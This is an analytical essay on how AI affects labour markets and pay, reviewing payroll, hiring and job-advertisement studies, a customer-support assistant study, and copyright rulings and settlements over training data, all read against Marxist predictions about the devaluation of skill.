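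The exposure score doesn't predict how many people will lose their jobs. If AI halves the time a translator needs per page, and the price falls enough for clients to order twice as many pages, the hours of work stay the same. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) adds that such scores measure technical feasibility and ignore the costs, laws and social attitudes that affect whether an employer adopts the technology.

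Exposure also does not determine what happens to pay. According to del Rio-Chanona's review, pay can rise if the technology takes over the parts of a job that need little expertise and leaves the difficult parts to specialists, but it can fall if the technology lets people without that expertise do the difficult parts, because many more people can then apply. The devaluation prediction covers only the second case.

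Exposure also changes as employers rewrite jobs. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured the exposure of individual job advertisements instead of occupations and found that senior positions were more exposed on average than junior ones. If exposure meant replacement, employers should have replaced senior staff first.

The Anthropic Economic Index is closer to actual use than a feasibility score is. It sorts conversations with Claude by task, and by whether the user hands the task over ("automation") or works on it with the model ("augmentation"), a distinction that a feasibility score doesn't make. However, it covers only one company's models.

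### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American employees. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups.

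From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of all ages in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall, so AI had not displaced workers on a large scale.

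Firms reduced the number of young workers in exposed occupations by hiring less. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs at every level of exposure, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed group as in the least exposed one.

The decline also depended on how people used AI. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation on the Anthropic index. The effect was smaller in each older age group and close to zero for workers over 50. Augmentation was not linked to losses in this way, and workers over 40 did slightly better where it was common. This is Brynjolfsson and colleagues' most useful result for the devaluation prediction, because jobs declined where users handed tasks over to AI, not simply where they used it a lot.

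They suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and courses, more easily than the tacit knowledge they gain through practice. That would be awkward for Vercellone, who saw mass schooling as the source of workers' new power over production, because employers could most easily do without the knowledge schools teach. The evidence is thin, though, because codified knowledge no longer predicts the decline once the analysis controls for the share of people in an occupation who have degrees.

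The gap may not be as large in the country as a whole. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and more of their jobs are exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth at ADP's clients, but only 2 points behind in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sources are close in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where changes to the survey's weights explain part of the difference.

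Administrative records give some support to the direction of these findings. Silicon Canals reports that an April 2026 Census Bureau working paper compared industries within states and found early-career employment 12% lower in the most exposed group ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mostly because of fewer hires.

### Interest rates, overhiring and taxes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they incurred it. Any of these could have reduced employment among young programmers, even without AI.

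Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for 22- to 25-year-olds, at firms the researchers could follow from 2018.

| Occupations made comparable by | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
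| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 (could be chance) |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much rising rates hurt office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

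Pandemic overhiring explains part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes the result, which also counts against the tax rule as the main cause. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate tax deduction for research done in the United States, but the gap kept growing over the following year.

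Education is a harder problem, because comparing only occupations with similar numbers of graduates halves the estimate. The smaller estimate is better if the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who were about to enter graduate jobs, or if employers needed fewer graduates for some reason other than AI. But if AI replaces what graduates learn, this comparison removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

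A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt beginners most, even if employers treated every occupation alike. When firms stop recruiting, an established accountant can keep working while a new graduate can't get a first job. Exposed occupations depend heavily on people who enter work at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so a slowdown that shuts out graduates can't be the whole explanation.

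### Employers that adopted AI

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do in an occupation. A more direct test compares employers that adopted AI with employers that didn't. Two large studies have done this, with opposite results.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These were 3.7% of the firms and had about 16% of the jobs. Junior employment at adopters and other firms had moved in parallel since 2015. From the beginning of 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend.

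As at ADP's clients, the cause was fewer hires, and junior staff at the adopters in fact became less likely to leave. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in these firms' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior ones. This is close to what Marx described, since employers were asking beginners less often for skills that a machine could supply.

Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways unrelated to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared each firm's junior staff with its own senior staff, which controls for anything that affects the whole firm, and found no sign that junior jobs at adopters were unusually sensitive to interest rates. The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that AI caused the decline, which began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that managers expected automation and stopped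 recruiting for jobs they thought would soon disappear. In that case, beginners lost work because of what managers expected AI to do, and the jobs could come back if managers expected too much.

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. The workers, in 11 highly exposed occupations ranging from accountants to teachers, reported whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effects on users' earnings and hours were no larger than 2% in either direction. The average effect on total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots was also within 2%.

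Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged the use of AI chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate how much of the fall AI could still explain. Their margin of error allows for a drop of up to a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of jobs at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. About 43% of workplaces did so, which means AI could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, so other causes account for more than three quarters of the fall.

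That calculation assumes that AI had little influence on employers that didn't encourage its use. If news about AI led managers in both groups to freeze recruitment, hiring would fall equally in both and the comparison would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such anticipatory freezes as one possible cause of the decline.

The two studies also define adoption very differently. The Danish study counts firms that encourage staff to use chatbots, which takes little effort. The other counts firms that advertise for a specialist to build AI into their work, which suggests they plan to reorganize it. The Danish result is good evidence that chatbots alone did little to jobs or pay by the end of 2024, but it doesn't cover the software agents that spread afterwards.

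### Changes in job advertisements

Two studies of job advertisements in the Lightcast database cover a later period. Wang and colleagues used 9.4 million advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They had a language model list the tasks in each one and classify which of them generative AI could speed up substantially. Average exposure to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

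To explain why average exposure fell, Wang and colleagues separated changes in which jobs employers advertise from changes in what those jobs involve. Suppose half of all advertisements are for analysts, with an exposure of 60%, and half are for nurses, with 20%, so the average is 40%. Later, analysts make up only 40% of advertisements and their exposure has dropped to 55%, so the average is 34%. The shift toward nurses alone would have lowered the average by 4 points, and the change in analyst jobs alone by 2.5. The interaction between the two offsets half a point, so the total decline is 6 points. From the third quarter of 2023 on, the shift between jobs accounted for 52% of the actual decline, changes within jobs for 39.5%, and the interaction for the rest.

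When jobs are redesigned on this scale, counting them by title misses much of the change. A firm can keep hiring junior analysts but stop asking them to write summaries. It is less certain that AI caused the change. Average exposure had stopped rising before ChatGPT existed, and the slump in technology hiring would also have moved advertisements away from exposed jobs. The study also can't show what people did once they were hired.

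*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as databases and code editors to carry out several steps. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models, supplied data covering about 2% of the world's AI use. Responses that ended with the model calling a tool accounted for 0.3% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 and 76.8% in September 2026.

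The researchers had no direct record of which companies used AI agents, so they inferred each firm's exposure from its share price. A firm counted as highly exposed if its stock tended to rise, after allowing for the market as a whole, in weeks when agent use grew quickly. They then matched 1,784 listed companies to 34.8 million job advertisements. Firms one standard deviation more exposed than average had 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. After the coding agent Claude Code 2.0 came out in September 2025, the difference over six months was 4.7%. It came mainly from non-senior jobs, and the effect for senior jobs was not statistically significant.

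Exposed firms later mentioned agents more often in their reports to investors, which suggests that the measure captures some real exposure. But each estimate rests on about 26 weeks of share prices, which many other things affect. Borri and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the weekly growth of agent use on open-weight models and on closed ones. If agents were spreading through the economy as a single trend, the two growth rates should have moved together. The hiring result adds to the evidence that junior hiring weakened where investors saw a link to agents, but it is weaker evidence than a study that observes adoption.

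### Has pay fallen?

AI has hardly affected employees' pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in the growth of base pay between more and less exposed occupations, or between age groups. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in pay growth for chatbot users, and 97.7% of users said AI had not affected their earnings. Borri and colleagues found no decline in advertised wages.

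Average pay can rise even while individual workers' pay falls, if firms hire fewer beginners. Suppose a firm has ten beginners on $60,000 and ten colleagues on $80,000, for an average of $70,000. With only five beginners, the average would be about $73,300, although nobody had received a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new recruits. Pay after inflation grew more slowly for people of all ages who stayed in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relation to exposure. These findings cover base pay, which leaves out bonuses and stock, and those matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

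Wages usually change slowly. Employers dislike cutting the pay of existing staff, and other research suggests that they seldom cut starting salaries either, so hiring may fall before pay does. But a Marxist who relies on this explanation has to expect starting pay in exposed jobs to fall eventually, and in the payroll data it had not fallen three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

Freelancers have no salary to protect them, and clients can stop ordering at any time. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that on online platforms, demand for AI-related work rose, while demand for work that AI could readily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. Wang and colleagues also mention lower earnings in such work in their survey of the research. This is the clearest case of devaluation so far, but online freelancing is a small and unusual part of the labor market, where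 clients buy a finished text rather than a person's time.

Comparing pay within occupations also misses people who never entered them. A graduate who would have started as an analyst on $65,000 might instead take a warehouse office job on $45,000. Pay in both occupations would be unchanged, but the graduate would earn $20,000 a year less from the same training. Enough such graduates would form a reserve army in Marx's sense and hold down pay in the jobs they crowd into. The payroll data show no sign of that yet, since young people's pay also kept up with older workers' pay in less exposed occupations. None of these studies measures the individual loss, which would require following graduates from college into whatever work they found.

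So far, the evidence supports the devaluation prediction more for hiring than for pay, and only for beginners. Experienced employees in the same occupations have kept their jobs and their wages.

### Benanav and the weak-demand explanation

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). At that unemployment rate, the reserve army of labor is small by the official count.

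Layoffs attributed to AI are a poor guide to its effect on employment. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count also depends on the reasons companies choose to give, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming poor sales. AI has also created some work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend.

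Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports a larger estimate, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attribute the shortfall to people never being hired, which fits the payroll studies, and name AI only as a possible cause. Unlike the fall of 700,000, the 1.5 million estimate assumes that the old trend was sustainable.

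In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), Aaron Benanav agreed with automation theorists that the world has too few good jobs, but offered a Marxist explanation in which automation plays very little part. He argued that from the 1970s on, the world's factories could make more than they could profitably sell. Firms invested less, growth slowed, and services couldn't replace manufacturing as the main source of growth because their productivity rises slowly.

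His argument relies on simple arithmetic:

growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in productivity

If output grows by 4% a year and productivity by 2%, employment grows by about 2%. If output growth drops to 1.5%, employment shrinks by about half a percent a year, even though machines are improving no faster than before. Factory workers who lose their jobs this way will blame the machines. Most can't afford to stay unemployed, so they take part-time, insecure or badly paid work. Benanav therefore sees underemployment as the real problem, and a low unemployment rate doesn't refute his argument.

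Some of the evidence supports him. American productivity was still growing at about its postwar average rate, whereas a wave of automation across the economy should make it grow faster. In Denmark, beginners' position worsened both at workplaces that encouraged AI and at those that didn't.

Other evidence fits Benanav's argument less well. A general lack of demand should hurt young workers in most occupations, but at ADP's clients their numbers grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. The split between white-collar jobs and the rest is just as hard to explain by weak demand alone. The United States also wasn't short of profits or investment in 2026, when after-tax profits were at a record share of GDP and companies were spending heavily on data centers. Benanav could answer that many of the less exposed jobs are the poor substitutes he had in mind. The payroll study can't settle that point,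 because its main results exclude part-time workers and it doesn't measure whether people are using their training.

His theory covers fifty years and the whole world, so a few years of American hiring can't refute it. But it explains this gap between young workers less well than automation or the expectation of automation does. A strong recovery in hiring would be a better test of these explanations. Weak demand would have been the obstacle if employers then hired beginners in exposed occupations at the old pay and in the old numbers, but not if hiring recovered everywhere except in those jobs.

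## Customer support agents whose conversations trained an assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. A software supplier trained an AI assistant on the agents' own conversations, and their employer measured how they then worked with it. The study gives more direct evidence of whether a machine has taken over anyone's skill than payroll records, which show whom employers hire. Its results bear on the devaluation prediction and on the claim that capital profits from knowledge without paying the people who produced it.

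### How the assistant learned

Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, some of them for subcontractors. They answered technical questions by text, and a typical chat took 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. The best agents asked more questions at the start to avoid solving the wrong problem.

The supplier built the assistant on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past chats labeled with how long they took and whether the agent had solved the problem. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this helped the assistant pick up skills that are hard to write down, such as when to ask a question or how to calm an angry customer. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only agents saw the suggestions, and they ignored about 62% of them.

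The company introduced the assistant mainly between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021, about two years before ChatGPT, so the tool was weak by current standards. The budget was limited and only two people trained agents to use it, so members of the same team got access at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't have it yet. Managers decided who went first and may have favored stronger agents, but the estimated gain was no smaller when the researchers used the date a team first got access instead of each agent's own date.

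### Novices and top agents

With the assistant, agents resolved an average of 2.27 issues per hour instead of 1.97, a gain of 15%. They finished chats faster and handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved and customers' survey ratings hardly changed.

The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour with the assistant, which implies a rise from about 1.4 to 1.9. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their solution rate and customer ratings fell slightly. New agents without the assistant started at about 1.8 issues per hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, compared with two months for new agents who had it.

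In an NPR report by Wong and Ma (2023), Raymond explained that the assistant had little to offer good agents because it was trained on what they were already doing. The slight decline in their work may have come from distraction, or from accepting an adequate suggestion instead of thinking of a better reply. Top agents followed more of the suggestions as the months passed, even though they gained little from them.

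It is harder to show that the assistant passed on the top agents' skill in particular. The similarity between weak and strong agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, but people who share a tool will write more alike no matter whose chats trained it. The company also had no version of the assistant trained without the top agents' chats, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from those chats and how much from GPT-3's general training or the links to documents.

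A later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba had a stronger design. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support agents with less than a year's experience. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents with access identified problems 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall, partly because they used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days.

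The weakest agents again gained the most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted these agents' routines, because those who used it spent longer in other chats and kept customers waiting. The pattern appeared at two companies whose agents did quite different work, though the average gain at Alibaba was far below 15%.

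### Learning, turnover and customers

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that weaker workers' gains in laboratory experiments may come from pasting in AI-written text. At the software company, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages to check whether agents had learned anything. In September 2020, for example, an engineer testing the system crashed it, and for a while almost no chats received suggestions.

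When the assistant was down, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The improvement was small after one month of use and larger after three, as one would expect if they were learning. Agents who had followed many suggestions early on improved, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and chats during outages may have been easier than usual. Agents also chose how often to follow suggestions, so the keener learners may have followed more of them.

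Customers wrote in a noticeably friendlier tone to agents who had the assistant. Requests to speak to a manager, which had come up in about 6% of chats, fell by nearly a quarter. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the attrition rate was about 10 percentage points lower than the normal 25%. That result is less certain than the productivity gain, because managers may have given access to people they expected to stay.

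### Support desks in 2025 and 2026

The software company's assistant advised human agents, but many newer systems answer customers directly. In June 2026, Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, whose AI agent resolves requests from start to finish by chat, email or phone (Salesforce, 2026). Such a system can take over the whole conversation, including the part a novice would have learned from.

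Some firms have cut support staff heavily. Salesforce's chief executive, quoted in Customer Experience Dive, said its support staff had fallen from about 9,000 to about 5,000. He credited AI agents, which Salesforce sells, so his claim also promotes its product. The broadcaster Sky cut 2,000 contact-center jobs in 2025 in an AI-led restructuring, according to CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds*.

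The lender Klarna began recruiting human support staff again in 2025, and its chief executive admitted that it had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to save money (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...*).

Surveys suggest that large cuts are unusual. When the research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 support managers in October 2025, 20% had reduced staff because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and handled more customers. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a newer Gartner survey of 275 managers, in which 21% had made cuts, averaging 16.7% of staff over 18 months. If the firms were all the same size and the others cut nobody, the cuts would total about 3.5% of all support staff.

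In the newer survey, 7% of managers had rehired people after earlier cuts and 11% planned to. Gartner (2026) had predicted in February that half the companies that cut support staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. Rehiring suggests some employers overestimated how much of the agents' skill the software had absorbed, though it may be weak evidence about newer systems.

Hiring freezes were more common than forced cuts, reported by 45% of managers compared with 20%. An assistant can bring gains to novices who already have the job, but a freeze keeps other beginners from being hired.

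### Dividing the gain from copied skill

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay, so any estimate of how the gain was divided has to use an invented wage. Suppose each resolved issue adds $10 of value and agents earn $11.82 an hour, which is 60% of the value they add without the assistant.

| Situation | Issues per hour | Value added per hour | Pay per hour | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
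| Before the assistant | 1.97 | $19.70 | $11.82 | 60% |
| With it, pay unchanged | 2.27 | $22.70 | $11.82 | 52% |
| With it, share unchanged | 2.27 | $22.70 | $13.62 | 60% |
| With it, pay unchanged, $1 hourly fee to the supplier | 2.27 | $21.70 | $11.82 | 54% |
| With it, pay unchanged, value per issue down to $8.68 | 2.27 | $19.70 | $11.82 | 60% |

The firm gets $3.00 more per hour, and agents would need $1.80 of it to keep their share. That is a 15% raise, which matches the rise in productivity and would be the same percentage at any assumed wage. In the last row, competition has forced down the price of support, so its buyers get the gain, which is how extra surplus value disappears in *Capital*.

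Agents at the company earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. If the hourly wage stayed the same, bonuses would have to rise by 38% to 76% to raise total pay by 15%. The managers thought bonuses may have gone up, but warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. Top agents would have the most to lose from higher targets, because the assistant hadn't made them more productive.

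If 100 agents on the same pay together resolve 30 more issues an hour, worth $300, they need $180 of that to keep labor's share at 60%. Bonuses based only on additional issues resolved would give the 20 best agents nothing, although their chats counted most in the training. Setting aside a tenth of the $300 for them would pay each $1.50 an hour, a raise of about 13%. The other 80 could then split the remaining $150, about $1.88 each, and the firm would keep $120.

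The study reports no such payment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe that top agents became more valuable to the firm because they produced training data as well as solving customers' problems. They suggest that policies that pay people for contributing to a model could become important. One manager told them that some contact centers already had skilled agents reviewing AI suggestions and writing better ones. Those agents at least did this work during paid hours, and their role fits the prediction about supervision.

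New agents gained skill and pleasanter customers, and perhaps higher bonuses for a time. Customers got shorter chats, but they were no more satisfied in surveys. The firm's gain is the easiest to see. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that it could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work. (A 15% gain implies 13%; the lower figure matches the 14% gain in their 2023 version.)

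### Did the agents' skill lose value?

A Marxist can point out that the software supplier turned the agents' collective skill into a product that their employer paid for. Pasquinelli's labor theory of automation, in which machines copy an existing division of labor, fits this case only loosely, because the agents all did much the same job and the assistant learned from differences in how well they did it. Alquati's research at Olivetti, where management stored the information contained in workers' small judgments, is a closer precedent.

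The company could answer that it had already paid for those conversations by the hour, as it would pay an employee to write a manual. That is a reasonable defense of its right to use them, but it doesn't address the agents' bargaining power. Agents who knew how to diagnose unusual faults used to take that knowledge with them when they changed jobs, and a replacement needed eight months or more to catch up with an experienced colleague. With the assistant, a replacement needed only two months. In Marx's theory, a skill that takes less training has less value, even if the person who has it works as well as ever.

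The outages count against the harsher version of the prediction, in which skill leaves the worker and stays in the machine. Some of the skill passed to other workers, who kept it when the assistant stopped working. They were also more likely to stay in the job, at least while the company was using AI to assist people rather than replace them. But employers can pay less for a skill as it spreads. Mainstream economists also expect this when a technology lets less expert people do difficult work, so a narrower pay gap between novices and top agents wouldn't favor Marx over them.

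Whether firms pay agents for training data would be a better test of the two views. If good conversations improve the assistant, firms competing for staff should offer more to the agents who produce them, whereas Virno, Vercellone and Pasquinelli would expect firms to use the conversations without paying extra. The result may depend on how fast the product changes, because an employer has a reason to pay for solutions to new software faults but not for chats the assistant has already learned from.

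## What authors, annotators and researchers are paid for making a model

A large language model draws on the work of far more people than a support assistant does. Authors wrote the books and articles in its training data, annotators write and grade sample answers, and researchers design the model and its training. Comparing their pay is a way to test both the unpaid-knowledge prediction and Vercellone's prediction of a split between an elite with some income from capital and a downgraded majority.

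### The Anthropic book settlement

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, who emailed major publishers about licenses and then let the talks lapse. Instead, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, often secondhand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Three authors sued the company in August 2024. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled on the copying the following June in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

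American law allows "fair use" of copyrighted work without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. Alsup held that training was fair use because the model learned statistical relationships between fragments of text to produce new text, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books. He held that scanning the printed books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a copy Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use.

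Alsup compared the model to a human reader. Readers may have to pay for a book, but he found it "unthinkable" to charge them again whenever they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He is right that novelists don't owe royalties to everyone they have read. But a novelist who has learned from a thousand books might write one a year, while a company can sell the use of a model to millions of customers at once.

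The piracy claim was heading for trial when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved the deal in July 2026 and put the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs. It also cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million requested to $101.6 million. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. If those owners also share the money for unclaimed works, each claimed work will bring about $3,100 even after costs.

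The first payments, about 70% of each award, were due in the week of November 23, according to the official website of the Anthropic Copyright Settlement. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, puts them at $2,203.56 per work. The default split for a traditionally published book gives the author half, so the author would receive around $1,560 once the full award is paid.

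This money compensates owners for piracy, not for training. Only books registered in time with the US Copyright Office qualified, and the court rejected several Italian publishers' request to widen the list. The award for each book is four times the $750 legal minimum for ordinary infringement, however much the model learned from it. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of the two pirate libraries in the case, but Anthropic told the court that the libraries were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Both statements can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially, but then the payment can't be a price for the knowledge in Claude.

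Under Alsup's ruling, a company can legally obtain that knowledge for the price of one copy of each work. Used copies of all 482,460 works at $10 each would have cost Anthropic $4.8 million, excluding scanning, or about 1/300 of the settlement. The authors would have received none of it, because they earn no royalties on secondhand sales.

The ruling contains some good evidence for the unpaid-knowledge prediction. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, but would have had to spend more on staff writers to produce examples of good prose, engineers to improve bad examples, and energy for additional training. The books therefore saved the company wages, much as free scientific knowledge benefited Marx's factory owners.

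### Licensing deals

Some owners have negotiated payment in advance. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 it reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 for each selected nonfiction book licensed to an AI company for three years, with the same amount going to the publisher.

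The licensing deals are evidence against the claim that AI companies never pay for knowledge. But the sums are reportedly fixed, so they don't grow with revenue from the models. They also go to whoever owns the copyright. A newspaper that owns its reporters' articles can license them without paying the reporters extra, and in that case the newspaper, rather than the AI company, is failing to pay for the added use of their knowledge.

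If AI companies paid for all training text in proportion to its length, most authors would get very little. Suppose the companies set aside $1 billion a year for 10 trillion tokens of text. A book of 100,000 words has roughly 130,000 tokens and would earn $13 a year. Companies might reasonably give good books more weight, since Anthropic valued them for their writing. At a hundred times the ordinary rate, the book would still earn only $1,300, and less once other books got the same weight. An individual author has little reason to sue over such a sum, which is why publishers, class actions and collecting societies matter so much.

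### Rulings in the United States and Europe

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favor because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. But he thought that training without permission would often be illegal. He rejected Alsup's comparison of training to teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person could use a model to produce countless competing works. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that both rulings depend on the evidence in their own cases.

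The first American appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the AI company, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, had trained a search tool for lawyers on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of court opinions that editors at Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service write. In September 2026, the Third Circuit held that this use was "minimally transformative at best" because Ross was building a rival to Westlaw, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports.

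The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). According to Williams (2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*), American courts had still not settled the matter in November 2026.

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive contains an exception that lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. In November 2025 a Munich court read this exception narrowly in a case against OpenAI brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the exception covered copies made to prepare training data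 but not the training itself. The court also held that lyrics a model had memorized counted as copies.

OpenAI had argued that ChatGPT doesn't store particular texts. Judge Schwager replied that anyone who uses other people's content must pay for it or get permission, RTTNews reported. The court ordered OpenAI to disclose its revenue from the copies and to compensate GEMA, according to IRIS Merlin. Of these rulings, this one comes closest to linking songwriters' pay to a model's earnings. It isn't final; the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending before a higher court.

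The EU's highest court is considering whether training a model counts as copying and whether the exception covers it, in a case between the publisher Like Company and Google (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026). The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, has said in a non-binding opinion that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves and reuses press articles in real time (Digital Policy Alert). British law is no clearer, because Getty Images withdrew its claim about training from its case against Stability AI (Grünecker, *AI and Copyright Law*).

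### Whether copyright encloses common knowledge

In these cases, some of the world's largest companies want less intellectual property protection, which fits poorly with Vercellone's argument that owners use intellectual property to make knowledge scarce. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Meta are among those arguing that training on unlicensed work is both legal and necessary.

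His account fits the Westlaw case best. Court opinions are public, and Thomson Reuters, a large company, owns the headnotes that make them easier to search. Its editors wrote the headnotes, but the company held the right to stop Ross from using them. It had not enclosed the opinions themselves, though, and anybody could still read them, summarize them and use them for training.

The novels in the Anthropic case fit his account poorly. Andrea Bartz's thrillers weren't common property before she wrote them. Copyright protects the way she told a story but not the methods or concepts in it, so unlike a patent, it leaves knowledge open for everyone to use. In this case it gave some of the people who produced the text a way to get paid, though they had to share the money with publishers and lawyers.

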